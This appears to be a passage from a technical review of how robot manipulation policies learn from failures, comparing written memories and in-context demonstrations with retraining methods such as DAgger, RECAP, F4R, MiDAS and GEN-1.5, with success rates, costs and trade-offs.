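A record of failures helps only if the model can infer from it what to change. PhysMem's results fit this explanation. With four or five bricks, its memory raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate by 23 points, GPT-5.1's by 14, Qwen3-VL's by 12 and Gemini-ER-1.5's by 5. The models that succeeded more often without memory gained more from it. Li and colleagues conclude that the memory mostly draws out knowledge already in the model. If so, better general models should learn more from the same failures, without any change to the memory software.

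### Practising in a simulator

Failing on a real robot is slow and can break things. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, therefore let a model practise in simulation and write what it learns into a text file. The weights stay frozen throughout. Their system, RoboScript, works like this:

1. From a single demonstration, the model writes a task memory, which describes the role of each object, the order of the steps, and how to grasp and place things relative to their parts.
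2. The robot practises the demonstrated scene until it succeeds fairly reliably.
3. It then tries new simulated scenes. After a failed first attempt, a reviewing model edits a copy of the memory, and the robot tries the scene again, up to twice.
4. The edits enter the shared memory only if one of these retries succeeds. The number of edits allowed per revision falls from four to one as practice goes on.
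5. Practice stops when three of the last five first attempts have succeeded, and the memory is then frozen.

RoboScript with the model GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded in 83.4% of 1,000 attempts across all 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0. The best trained policy in the comparison, 4D-WAM, reached 61.7% after training on 50 demonstrations per task. In scenes with the usual background, the two were almost equal, at 83.6% and 81.5%. When textures, lighting, table height and clutter varied, RoboScript reached 83.2% and 4D-WAM 41.8%. Fang and colleagues left out policies trained on such varied scenes, so the comparison doesn't show how RoboScript would do against a policy with broader training data.

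Learning from failure explains only part of this result. On ten of the tasks, a memory written from the demonstration alone gave 69.0% success, and practice raised this to 78.5%. Without a demonstration, practice lowered success to 56.5%, from 68.0% with the instruction alone. Much of this loss came from two tasks that the robot never learned and scored zero on. A robot that starts with a poor understanding of the task can apparently fill its memory with bad lessons.

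The test in the fourth step is also weaker than PhysMem's. If a robot succeeds on a scene half the time regardless of what its memory contains, and the two retries are independent, an edit that changes nothing would still pass 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²).

Fang and colleagues froze the task memories, then tested whether the model could keep improving by reviewing its own results. In three rounds of 500 attempts each, a reflection model read the records of the previous round and wrote extra guidance. The guidance fixed some failures but caused new ones, for a net gain of 18 successes in the first round, 7 in the second and 1 in the third. Over the same period, the guidance grew from 74 to 112 entries. The model seems to have fixed the easy problems first, and the later gains are too small to distinguish from chance.

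The lessons also worked outside simulation. After software adjusted the memories for a real two-armed robot of a different type, the robot succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts across four tasks, including pressing a bell and stacking two bowls.

### Wrong explanations and stale lessons

A wrong explanation can come from a success as well as a failure. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a robot that puts a pen in a holder. In four of its seven successful practice attempts, the task counted as complete only during a late adjustment, when the pen already seemed to be in place. The stored lesson described the cause as unclear but still recommended such adjustments. With that lesson, the robot succeeded in only 5 of 20 tests.

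The more common problem in that study was reusing a stored recipe that no longer fitted the situation. Of 93 failed tests, 41 involved movements close to coordinates in the memory. But reusing coordinates isn't always a mistake. When the robot tightened a nut, it stayed close to the stored positions in its 14 successes as well as its 6 failures. RoboScript avoids the problem by rejecting any memory entry that contains absolute positions. An entry can specify grasping a mug by the middle of its handle, but not moving to a particular point above the table.

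Even general rules can become outdated. Li and colleagues sorted PhysMem's 24 failures in trials with four or five bricks by cause. About 40% came from applying a rule too broadly, such as using a rule about thin bricks on wide ones. Another 35% came from rules that were no longer true. The software typically needed two to four more attempts to discard an outdated rule. Discarding rules faster would shorten this delay, but a single unlucky attempt could then delete a good rule.

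In the remaining quarter of failures, the principle was right but the planner ignored or misapplied it. PragmaBot had the same problem. Qu and colleagues traced seven of 19 failed first tries to errors in GPT-4o's reasoning. In most of those seven, it treated a relevant lesson as irrelevant. In one case, a lesson in memory was to clear away an obstacle, but GPT-4o didn't count the mug in front of a tennis ball as one.

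Learning from failure also depends on the robot correctly detecting whether it has failed. In picking tasks, GPT-4o wrongly reported failure in 4 of 60 cases and wrongly reported success in 3 of 60. RoboScript had more trouble with false successes. In 47 of its 166 failed attempts with GPT-6.1-Sol, its own check accepted a final state that the simulator rejected. A robot that stores lessons from such attempts will treat a method that failed as one that works.

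Some systems check what they learn from a failure before using it. *CarryOn* (2026) lets a model revise grasp settings and recovery procedures after failures, and rejects revisions with the wrong format or with numbers outside the permitted range. This check can stop an absurd gripper height, but not a plausible one based on a wrong explanation of the failure. *ReTrace* (2026) keeps pending corrections in a separate part of its memory and looks for causes across the stages of a task, since a cup that falls during placement may have been grasped poorly several steps earlier.

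Because the lessons are text, a human operator can also read them and correct a rule that is too general, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out. Storing lessons as text makes them easier to tamper with, but unintentional errors alone make review worthwhile.

### When the memory fills up

A household robot could collect thousands of lessons, but a model can read only a limited amount at once. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) notes that anything that no longer fits in the context is lost unless the system has stored it elsewhere. A larger context doesn't fully solve the problem, because irrelevant lessons can mislead the planner. When Qu and colleagues gave GPT-4o all 100 entries of PragmaBot's memory, its first planned action was right 74% of the time. With only a few relevant entries, it was right 89% of the time, using less than a seventh as much text. However, the search for relevant entries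 missed the relevant lesson in 4 of the 19 failed first tries.

Deleting lessons is another option. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), a language model merges duplicate lessons in the memory, removes contradictions and discards vague advice such as "verify before grasping". To help the model decide, the software counts how often other parts of the system retrieved each lesson and how often the attempt then succeeded. These counts are an imperfect guide, since a lesson that comes up only on hard tasks will have a poor record even if it helps.

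In PhysMem, forgetting had little effect on the success rate. Without it, the rate was 2 percentage points higher with four or five bricks and 3 points lower with six to eight, and both differences could be due to chance. But without forgetting, the planner had to process 3.4 to 4.8 times as much text.

### Can a lesson replace a missing skill?

The lessons so far mostly change which action the robot takes, in what order, or where. They are much less useful when the robot has chosen the right action but can't perform it. For example, *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) describes a model trained to keep a short written summary of what the robot has done and what comes next, and to give π0.5 one subtask at a time. In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a radio, press its button and put it down. Without the summary,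 π0.5 tended to skip the button. With it, the model correctly kept the button press as the next step, but success at pressing rose only from 0% to 10%. The robot still missed the button, or pressed at the wrong angle or with the wrong force.

The summary did help with some failures. After a missed grasp on a real robot, it recorded that the object wasn't secured, and the robot opened its gripper and tried again. But the success rate for picking up a block rose only from 50% to 55%, or one extra success in 20 attempts.

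Zeng and colleagues' results show a similar limit. Astra failed every attempt to sweep up rubbish with a brush and dustpan or fold a towel in half, whether it had no memory, a history or the full LEXP system. Both tasks need two arms to work together, and the towel also changes shape as it moves. The results show no sign of progress on these tasks, though six attempts per condition are too few to prove that lessons are useless for them.

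Whether a lesson can help the robot open the push-latch drawer therefore depends on what the robot can already do. PragmaBot has a pushing skill, so a lesson such as "if a smooth front doesn't move when pulled, press it" could be enough if the skill can produce a short press in the right place. The same lesson wouldn't help a policy that has learned only to pull.

A robot's abilities can be extended without changing its weights, either by adjusting the numbers that control an existing skill or by writing new skills as programs. *CarryOn* adjusts the height at which the gripper makes contact, and a similar change might turn a general push into a press that releases a latch. Before RoboScript learns individual tasks, it looks for parts of the demonstrations that its existing skills can't reproduce, and a coding model writes programs for those parts. The software accepts a program only if it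 also works when the object is somewhere else.

Programs of this kind work best when positions, directions and contact can describe the motion. Fang and colleagues report that cloth, cables and tasks requiring close coordination between two arms remain difficult. Execution problems, such as empty grasps and dropped objects, still caused 52 of RoboScript's 166 failures with GPT-6.1-Sol, and understanding why an object slipped doesn't necessarily help the robot grip it.

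## What does retraining repair, and what does it cost?

A robot whose policy has learned only to pull needs retraining to open the push-latch drawer, unless an engineer writes a program for pressing. How widely retraining helps depends mostly on which situations the new training data cover.

### Labelling the policy's own mistakes

Ordinary demonstrations cover the situations that a skilled operator gets into. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the method of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, adds the situations that the policy gets into by itself:

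1. Engineers train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. The policy controls the robot, and a computer records every observation. In early rounds, the expert may take some of the steps.
3. An expert gives the correct action for each recorded observation.
4. The new pairs of observation and action join all the earlier ones in a single dataset.
5. Engineers train a new policy on the whole dataset and return to the second step. After the last round, they keep the version that does best in tests.

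In the drawer example, the first policy closes the gripper on air in front of the smooth wood. That view enters the dataset, and the expert labels it with a press instead of a pull. If the next policy presses too gently to release the latch, the following round adds labels for that situation too.

With enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy that roughly meets the milder bound described earlier, uTε, which grows in proportion to the task length T instead of its square. If ε is 0.01 and an error loses the robot at most five steps, the bound is five lost steps in a 100-step task and ten in a 200-step task. A robot that never recovers from an error would lose about 37 and 114 steps.

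The two values of ε measure different things, though. For DAgger, ε is the lowest error rate that any policy of the chosen type can reach on the situations collected over all the rounds. If a locked and an unlocked microwave look the same and the policy has no memory, that rate stays high however many rounds the engineers run.

The guarantee also assumes that the expert knows the right action even in situations a skilled person would never get into. Choosing the right joint movements from a recorded image, without seeing their effect, is also hard. Many robot systems therefore use human-gated DAgger, in which an operator watches the robot, takes over when it gets into trouble, and records the correction. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) use this version in *π*0.6* but warn that taking over disrupts the attempt, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little to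 improve subtler qualities such as speed.

### Learning from corrected failures

In a simulator, software can supply the corrections. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on successful attempts at simple tabletop tasks and then let it run until it failed. After each failure, a motion planner computed how to complete the task. They added about 1,000 of these corrected attempts to the 1,500 successful ones in the training data.

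Their full method, AFIL, also learns from 1,500 uncorrected failures. It trains two action generators on top of one shared vision-language model, one on successes and one on failures. At run time, the software steers each action away from what the failure generator proposes, with a strength of

λ = α × (1 − cos φ),

where φ is the angle between the two generators' predictions and α is a fixed scale. While the robot is still reaching for an object, successful and failed attempts look much the same, so φ is small and the steering is weak. It grows when the two predictions diverge, for example when a grasp starts to slip.

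The researchers tested the policies on unfamiliar objects and in cluttered scenes, with 75 attempts for each figure.

| Task | Trained on successes only | With corrected failures | Full AFIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an unfamiliar cylinder upright | 14.7% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| Stack two cubes in a cluttered scene | 16.0% | 41.3% | 48.0% |
| Sort unfamiliar fruit into a bowl | 10.7% | 54.7% | 64.0% |

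On average, the corrected failures account for 36 of the 44 percentage points gained, though some of that may reflect having 1,000 more training examples. The rest of the gain includes the effect of steering, which doesn't change the policy's weights. Zheng and colleagues also tested the same trained policy on a real arm with and without steering. Success at picking up a cube rose from 50% without steering to 92% with it, which is evidence for runtime adaptation rather than retraining.

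These tests used new objects, but the training tasks already included the motions, such as lifting a peg upright and stacking cubes. The results therefore don't show that a robot can learn from corrected failures to use an object in a new way.

### Learning from the outcome

Corrections are scarce on a real robot, but every attempt ends in success or failure. Amin and colleagues' RECAP method uses these outcomes for reinforcement learning. The robot attempts a task many times, sometimes with an operator ready to step in, and people record the outcome of each attempt.

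To work out which actions helped, RECAP charges the robot 1 for every step and a large penalty for failing. A separate network then learns to predict V, the negative of the number of steps left until success. The advantage of an action is

A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before).

Suppose the network predicts that a shirt will take 100 more steps. After the robot moves for 20 steps, the network predicts 70 more. The advantage is −20 − 70 + 100 = 10, so the movement saved ten steps. If the shirt instead slips during those 20 steps and the prediction rises to 130, the advantage is −50.

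The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with a short text label that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. Human corrections are always marked positive. At run time, the software supplies the positive label, and the policy produces the kind of action that label accompanied in training. This keeps the training close to ordinary imitation. Common reinforcement learning methods require the exact probability of each action, which policies based on flow matching don't readily provide.

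On two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours. One round of practice often produced a large improvement.

Learning from outcomes works only if the robot sometimes succeeds. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* tests how little human help this takes. Its method, MiDAS, fine-tunes π0.5 on a single demonstration and freezes the result. Reinforcement learning then trains a small added network to edit the actions that π0.5 proposes. On ten long LIBERO tasks, π0.5 never succeeded before this training. One demonstration raised the average success rate to 33.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 91.2%. Without the demonstration, the robot never succeeded, however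 long it practised. Even with the demonstration, the success rate stayed at zero in a simulated task of loading and closing a dishwasher.

Practice can also produce actions that the original policy would almost never propose. At one decisive moment in a LIBERO task, MiDAS chose an action 4.5 units away from the nearest of the fine-tuned π0.5's sampled proposals. Two other methods, one that imitates the policy's own successes and one that steers its random noise, chose actions only 0.02 to 0.11 units away, and both failed. This is only one example, but it illustrates an advantage of practice over choosing among the policy's proposals at run time.

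A robot that only pulls at push-latch drawers would gain little from practice alone, because it would record nothing but failures. A single demonstration or correction that shows the drawer being pressed could give it a successful example to learn from.

### Rebuilding a failure in simulation

Practising in the real world is slow, so Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *F4R*, move most of it into a simulator. Their system starts from failures on the real robot:

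1. A vision-language model reviews the video of a failed attempt and identifies the step that failed and the likely cause.
2. Software rebuilds the scene from a smartphone video of the workspace and from images that the robot takes of each object.
3. The software varies the conditions linked to the failure, such as the position of a bowl, and leaves the others alone.
4. Another program adapts old successful demonstrations to the varied scenes. The policy trains on the versions that work, together with the original real data.
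5. The policy practises in the same scenes by reinforcement learning and then returns to the real robot, where new failures start the next round.

In a separate test of the first step, GPT-5.5 identified both the failed step and its cause in 69 of 80 recordings, and in 74 after a second try. Four of the remaining six recordings involved slight changes in camera position.

Yu and colleagues tested four real tasks with 80 attempts per condition. F4R raised success from 62.5% to 93.75% under familiar conditions, and from 26.25% to 90% under the conditions that had caused failures. A policy retrained on an hour of new human demonstrations of those failure conditions reached 71.25% there, and one that practised on broadly randomised scenes reached 77.5%. F4R's lead over human demonstrations is too large to be chance, but its lead over broad randomisation is less certain, with a 95% confidence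 interval of about 1 to 24 points.

The hardest task was putting a block in a drawer and closing it. When the drawer faced a different direction than in the demonstrations, the original policy never closed it. Success on the whole task rose to 60% with the new human demonstrations and to 85% with F4R.

Most of the improvement came from the fourth step. Without it, reinforcement learning raised success under failure conditions only to 32.5%, presumably because the robot seldom succeeded by accident. The fourth step depends on a suitable old demonstration, and a recording of a pull can't be adapted into a press. The rebuilt drawer might also be wrong, because F4R uses an object's appearance to estimate how its parts move. A hidden latch would probably be missing from the simulation, and the robot would practise on a drawer that works differently from the real one.

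### How far a repair carries over

A household robot can't train separately for every cupboard, so a repair is much more useful if it carries over to other tasks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports an experiment that tested this. The researchers used ten changes in five matched pairs, such as a camera that moves before an attempt and one that moves during it. For each change, they collected ten demonstrations on each of eight tasks, or 800 in all. They fine-tuned π0.5 on these and 800 ordinary demonstrations, then tested it on eight other tasks under the same kinds of change.

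| What changes | π0.5 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the target | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Position of the container | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Obstacle on the path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Position of the camera | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Starting pose or displacement of the arm | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% |

More than two thirds of the average gain comes from obstacles. Without them, the average rises from 54.9% to 63.6%. Obstacle avoidance may have transferred easily because one simple change, such as lifting objects higher, works in many tasks. There is probably no such simple fix for a moved camera.

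The ordinary demonstrations covered all 40 LIBERO tasks, including the eight test tasks, so only the altered versions of those eight were new. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn to avoid obstacles in some tasks and then avoid them in other familiar tasks, which is a smaller step than avoiding them in a task it has never seen.

The MiDAS policies show how narrow a repair can be when practice covers only one situation. Their success rate on five LIBERO tasks averaged 88.7% in the usual scenes and 82.0% with objects of a different colour, texture or size. But when two objects swapped places, the rate fell to 0% on all five tasks.

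New shapes reduced success by very different amounts. With a differently shaped bowl that the robot could grasp in much the same way, success fell only from 98.7% to 90.7%. With a different mug, it fell from 89.3% to 20.7%. On two tasks with grocery items, it fell from 99.3% and 82.7% to below 3%. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* attributes the difference to whether the old way of making contact still works.

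More varied practice can extend the range of situations a policy handles. When the researchers gradually spread out the objects' starting positions during practice, the policy recovered most of the performance of a policy trained on 50 demonstrations, without any new demonstrations. This works for positions because the robot can start from nearby ones it already handles. Intermediate steps between pulling and pressing are harder to imagine.

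### What a repair costs

A single repair can require little human work. MiDAS used one demonstration per task, and the human demonstrations that Yu and colleagues compared with F4R took an hour to collect. Building the starting model often takes more effort. RECAP starts from a policy pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and people still have to judge the outcome of each new attempt.

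Practice on a real robot also requires resets, because someone or something has to put the objects back after each attempt. On a real two-armed robot, MiDAS raised success at putting a knife and a doughnut on a plate from 27% to 80% after five to six hours of practice. If each attempt took a minute, that would be 300 to 360 attempts, each needing a reset. Putting back a doughnut is easy, but cleaning up spilled coffee or replacing a broken glass is much harder.

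The amount of computing needed depends on how much of the policy changes. MiDAS trains a small network during practice and leaves the large model unchanged. RECAP trains a policy with about five billion parameters, plus a value network of 670 million. Each round starts again from the pretrained model and uses a growing dataset. F4R needed four data-centre processors for training and two more graphics cards to run 256 simulations in parallel.

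All of this delays the repair. F4R takes about an hour to prepare its data the first time, including 25–30 minutes to rebuild the workspace, which later repairs can reuse. Training takes additional time. An hour or a night of retraining is acceptable if the robot will use the same drawer every day, but it doesn't help someone who needs the cutlery now.

Of all the work retraining requires, testing the new version is the easiest to underestimate. Gradient updates can change how a policy behaves on any task, so testing only the repaired task isn't enough. Yu and colleagues ran 20 real attempts per task and condition. With 18 successes in 20, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in a skill's success rate from 95% to 90%, an engineer needs about 430 attempts with each version, for every skill.

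Simulation can reduce this work. Across 24 versions of a policy on eight tasks, success in F4R's rebuilt scenes correlated with success on the real robot at 0.76. That correlation is high enough to reject poor versions early, but a small drop in success on one task could easily go unnoticed.

### Does the robot forget older skills?

Training on new data can overwrite what a network learned from old data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Engineers design around this risk. Amin and colleagues found that restarting from the pretrained model in each round helped avoid drift. In the *LIBERO-Pro2.0* experiment, half of the training data were ordinary demonstrations, added to preserve existing abilities.

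F4R provides a more direct test. When Yu and colleagues left the original real data out of the retraining, the policy succeeded 85% of the time under familiar conditions, compared with 93.75% when they kept it. They conclude that the real data mainly prevent forgetting. But the difference is only seven successes in 80 attempts, which could be chance, and 85% is far above the policy's 62.5% before retraining. The policy may have learned less without the real data, but there is no sign in the average success rate that it forgot what it had learned before.

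Sun, Simchowitz and Song observed that long training had uneven effects. This is a clearer warning, because it suggests that a robot can lose part of a skill while training on that same skill.

Careful retraining also appears to preserve existing abilities. F4R's success rate at picking fruit reached 100% after the first round of repairs and stayed there for two more. MiDAS policies kept most of their tolerance for repainted objects and reworded instructions, probably because the practice stage leaves the vision-language model unchanged.

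These tests mostly cover the tasks that engineers were retraining the robot to do, so they provide little evidence about whether a robot that learns to press latches can still pour tea as well as before. Engineers can limit this risk by training small added components and keeping the original weights, as MiDAS does. The old policy then remains available, although the robot needs a way to select which version to use in each situation.

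### Can broader training replace repairs?

If a model already handles most homes, engineers will have less to repair. π0.7 is a useful test of this idea because it is a single general model that Ai and colleagues compared directly with RECAP's specialists. Without further training for any one task, it roughly matched the specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it completed more tasks per hour than they did at building boxes and folding varied laundry.

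But π0.7 had learned from attempts that the specialists made during their reinforcement learning. Ai and colleagues describe this as a form of distillation, in which the general model learns abilities that other models acquired through practice. When they removed all data from earlier policies' test runs, π0.7 did worse on all of these tasks. Broad training therefore spares the next user from retraining partly because the specialists have already been trained. This still saves work if thousands of robots share the same model.

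A model trained on so much mixed data may learn to copy slow or clumsy attempts. During training, π0.7 receives labels that give each attempt's speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. At run time, the software requests a fast, top-quality attempt without mistakes. In a laundry test, adding lower-quality demonstrations kept improving the model when it had these labels but could make it worse when it didn't. Task variety also mattered. Removing the 20% of robot data with the most diverse tasks hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random 20%.

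π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. It succeeds 60–80% of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them. That is impressive for an untrained task but too low for a robot working alone. At 70%, it would complete three such tasks in a row only about 34% of the time (0.7³). Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is so large that they can't be certain which tasks are new, so some of these successes may rely on similar recordings.

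Robots still needed help with longer unfamiliar tasks. A robot running π0.7 couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when just told to, but it could follow a person's spoken steps, such as opening the fryer and picking up the potato. The researchers then trained a planning model on those instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. This is still retraining, but it requires only spoken instructions and no new recordings of movements.

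A similar approach might work for the push-latch drawer. π0.7 can push down the plunger of a coffee press even though nobody collected robot data for that task, so a user might only have to tell it to press the drawer front. If the model can't turn that instruction into a short, firm press in the right place, someone will still have to record a demonstration.

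## How do runtime adaptation and retraining compare?

Few experiments test both runtime adaptation and retraining on the same model. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, an August 2026 blog post about a commercial robot model, reports one that does. With one 3–12 second demonstration in the model's context and its weights fixed, the robot succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After ten gradient updates on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, it succeeded in 83%.

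These figures don't isolate the effect of changing the weights, because the retrained versions also had about 50 times as many demonstrations. Putting demonstrations in the context sometimes worked better than one to five gradient updates on the same data, so much of the 24-point gap may come from the amount of data. But GEN-1.5's context holds only 30 seconds, too little for all 50 demonstrations.

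### Physical prompting

Generalist AI calls its runtime method physical prompting. A person records a task with a pair of handheld grippers, or the robot records one of its own attempts. The software puts the images and movements from that recording into the model's context, and the robot's latest observations fill the remaining space. The model then produces movements for the new scene. A recording from a simulator also works, although the model's training included no simulated data. In some cases, a person can perform the task by hand in front of the robot's cameras.

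The robot can combine two recorded demonstrations into a longer task. Given one demonstration of unzipping a pouch and another of taking money out of it, the robot did both in sequence and made connecting movements that neither recording contained. However, each recording leaves less room for the robot's own recent history. Two 12-second demonstrations leave only six seconds for that history.

Generalist AI did not train GEN-1.5 to use demonstrations this way. The model learned from continuous stretches of activity in homes, warehouses and factories, so even the switch from a recording to the current scene was new to it. The company says the cause of this ability is hard to pinpoint and offers two hypotheses. The first is that physical work is often repetitive, so the model may have learned to detect and continue repeating patterns. The second is that the training data may be "bursty", meaning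 that the same rare action occurs several times in a short period. Researchers have linked this property to in-context learning in language models.

Skills from a physical prompt are more brittle than skills from fine-tuning, although the robot can cope with some disturbances and recover from some mistakes.

The ten gradient updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist AI takes this as a sign that fine-tuning slightly rearranges knowledge the model already has. The percentage alone is weak evidence, since ten small steps can't change the weights much whatever the model learns. Stronger evidence is that ten steps were enough, when earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands. The robot's improvisations also support this interpretation. For example, after fine-tuning on demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a dustpan to lift the block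 and tip it in. But if the updates mostly bring out existing abilities, the 83% result doesn't show that five minutes of data could teach the model a motion it lacks.

### When five minutes of data repays itself

Whether the extra data is worth collecting depends on how often the robot will do the task. Suppose that each failure costs one minute of someone's time. Raising the success rate from 59% to 83% prevents 0.24 failures per attempt on average, which saves 0.24 minutes. If C is the extra cost of retraining, F the cost of a failure, and p₁ and p₂ the success rates before and after, the retraining repays itself after

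n = C / (F × (p₂ − p₁)) = 5 / (1 × 0.24) ≈ 21 attempts.

This ignores computing time. Three attempts are enough if each failure takes ten minutes to deal with because someone has to mop up coffee, but the number rises to 125 if each takes ten seconds.

Testing can take more time than data collection. If someone also spends half an hour checking that the new version still does its other jobs, C rises to 35 minutes. At one minute per failure, retraining then needs 146 attempts to save as much time as it took. A company whose thousand robots share one model would still reach 146 attempts quickly.

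### When one demonstration beats fine-tuning

A model trained to follow demonstrations can do better with a single demonstration than other models do after fine-tuning. *Any2Act* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired different recordings of the same task, drawn from 1.2 million real attempts, and trained a model to perform the task in one recording using the other as an example. On six new tasks that mostly combined familiar skills, the robot succeeded in 57.5% of attempts when given one demonstration as input, compared with 43.0% for π0.5 and 47.5% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, both fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task.

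With 600 attempts per model, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Any2Act was trained on the same type of robot used in the test, and the other two models probably had much less experience with it. The comparison therefore shows how well in-context learning can work, but not that it works better than fine-tuning for a given model.

Any2Act's ability to adapt also depends on its earlier training. With 400 hours of recordings instead of 10,000, its success rate on the same tasks was only 13.3%. RICL, too, needed a round of retraining before it could use examples. Such models can adapt in seconds in a customer's home because their developers did the slow training beforehand.

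Six further tasks required skills outside the original training, such as handling soft objects, so Ren and colleagues first fine-tuned Any2Act on 20 demonstrations per task. It then succeeded in 72.7% of attempts, compared with 47.5% for GR00T N1.7. The demonstration in the context still mattered after fine-tuning. When the original training covered only 400 hours of recordings, a policy given a demonstration succeeded in 35.2% of attempts on these tasks, compared with 9.5% for a comparable policy given only instructions.

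Fine-tuning results also vary between policies. *RoboColosseum* (2026) fine-tuned several pretrained policies with the same number of demonstrations for each task. Some learned a wide range of tasks, while others did well on only a few. We therefore can't infer from GEN-1.5's 83% how well another model would do with the same data.

Written lessons may work better than trained weights when the scene changes. In the varied scenes of the RoboScript tests, the three general models that Fang and colleagues tried kept 95–101% of their usual success, while the trained policies kept at most 65%. None of those policies had trained on such scenes.

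### The two routes side by side

The last column shows whether each comparison rests on measurements or on reasoning from how the routes work.

| | Runtime adaptation | Retraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first use | Seconds, once a demonstration exists | Minutes of data collection for GEN-1.5; an hour or more for F4R and MiDAS | Measured |
| New data | One short demonstration for GEN-1.5 and Any2Act; at least ten for RICL | About 50 demonstrations per task for GEN-1.5; one plus hours of practice for MiDAS | Measured |
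| Reliability | 59% for GEN-1.5 | 83% for GEN-1.5 | Measured, with unequal amounts of data |
| Computing per action | From almost no extra to about 40 times as much as π0.5 | No extra if the model stays the same size | Measured for runtime adaptation; reasoning for retraining |
| Persistence | As long as the software stores the information and supplies it | Until someone replaces the weights | Reasoning |
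| Interference with other skills | Only while the information is in the context | Possible on any task | Reasoning; few tests cover unrelated skills |
| Ease of reversal | Delete the demonstration or lesson | Restore the old weights, which also removes later improvements | Reasoning |
| New motor skill | Not from context alone; a new program can add some | Yes, if the training data or practice includes the motion | Partly measured |

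The range for computing time comes from Ren and colleagues, who timed five policies on the same type of processor. Any2Act took 180 milliseconds to produce two seconds of movement, plus 19 milliseconds to find its place in the demonstration. π0.5, which uses no demonstration, took 176 milliseconds. Two other policies that follow demonstrations needed 2.1 and 7.0 seconds. Putting a demonstration in the context therefore doesn't have to slow a robot down, but an inefficient design can make the robot far too slow to react. General models can be slower still. GPT-6 Astra, for example, takes about 15 seconds per decision.

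How long a robot keeps what it learns depends less on the route than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues point out that where a robot stores information and how long it keeps it are separate questions. A robot with fixed weights can keep a text file of lessons for years. The policy in *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026) changes some of its weights during an attempt and resets them before the next.

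Weight updates for different tasks may interfere with each other, since GEN-1.5's updates moved the weights in a different direction for each task. The 83% is an average over separately adapted versions, so it doesn't show that a single set of weights could hold all ten skills equally well. Context can also interfere if the software supplies the wrong information. PhysMem's planner did worse with raw records of similar scenes than with no memory.

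Limited evidence suggests that runtime adaptation may not give a robot new motor skills. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, history and stored lessons made GPT-6 Astra far more successful overall, but it still never succeeded at sweeping up rubbish or folding a towel.

### Ten updates between two tries

Some methods change the weights quickly enough to use the result on the next try. Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, leave the scene as it is after a failure, return the arm to its starting pose, and adapt the policy before the robot tries again:

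1. A separate network estimates how promising the situation was at each moment of the failed try. The software selects the 10% of action chunks with the worst change in this estimate.
2. For each of those moments, the policy proposes 64 other chunks. The software discards any that are too similar to the failed chunk or too far from it, then keeps the eight with the highest estimated value.
3. Ten gradient updates make the policy favour these chunks over the failed one.
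4. The robot tries again, with small random nudges added to its movements.

The updates in the third step minimise

−log σ(β × (ℓ₋ − ℓ₊)),

where ℓ₊ is the policy's prediction error on a better-rated chunk and ℓ₋ its error on the failed one. The number β sets the strength of the preference, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy gets better at predicting the preferred chunk relative to the failed one. The adaptation takes 1.5–3 seconds on one graphics card.

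On six simulated tasks, the original policy succeeded 47.0% of the time with a single try. With up to five tries, it reached 59.1% without learning and 63.4% with FAR. Retrying alone therefore accounts for about 12 of the 16 points gained. Another method, which keeps the policy's weights fixed, stores failed actions and picks the proposed action farthest from them. It reached 57.8%. Hao and colleagues suggest that the stored actions become less useful because a failed try often moves the object.

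The random nudges seem to help about as much as the gradient updates. In another comparison, plain retries gave 68.3% success, nudges alone 72.0%, updates alone 72.8%, and both together 74.9%. Results varied by 2 to 6 points between repeated runs, so these small differences are uncertain. Fast updates can also make the policy worse, as happened when there were too many of them. Success also fell to 61.3%, below plain retries, when the policy learned only to avoid its failed actions, without better ones to prefer.

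For the push-latch drawer, all 64 proposals would probably be pulls. FAR would train the policy to favor one pull over another, and the drawer would stay shut unless a random nudge pressed it.

### Weights that serve as a short-term memory

Test-time training can also update weights continuously, so that they act as a memory. In *RoboTTT*, the fast weights W belong to small networks inside the policy and change at every time step. The policy converts its current inputs into a key K and a value V, then makes the update

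Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇‖f(Kₜ; Wₜ₋₁) − Vₜ‖²,

where η is the step size and f is one of the small networks. The update makes f better at returning V when it later receives a similar key. Because the memory has a constant size, an action takes no longer to compute after 8,000 time steps, or nearly five minutes, than at the start.

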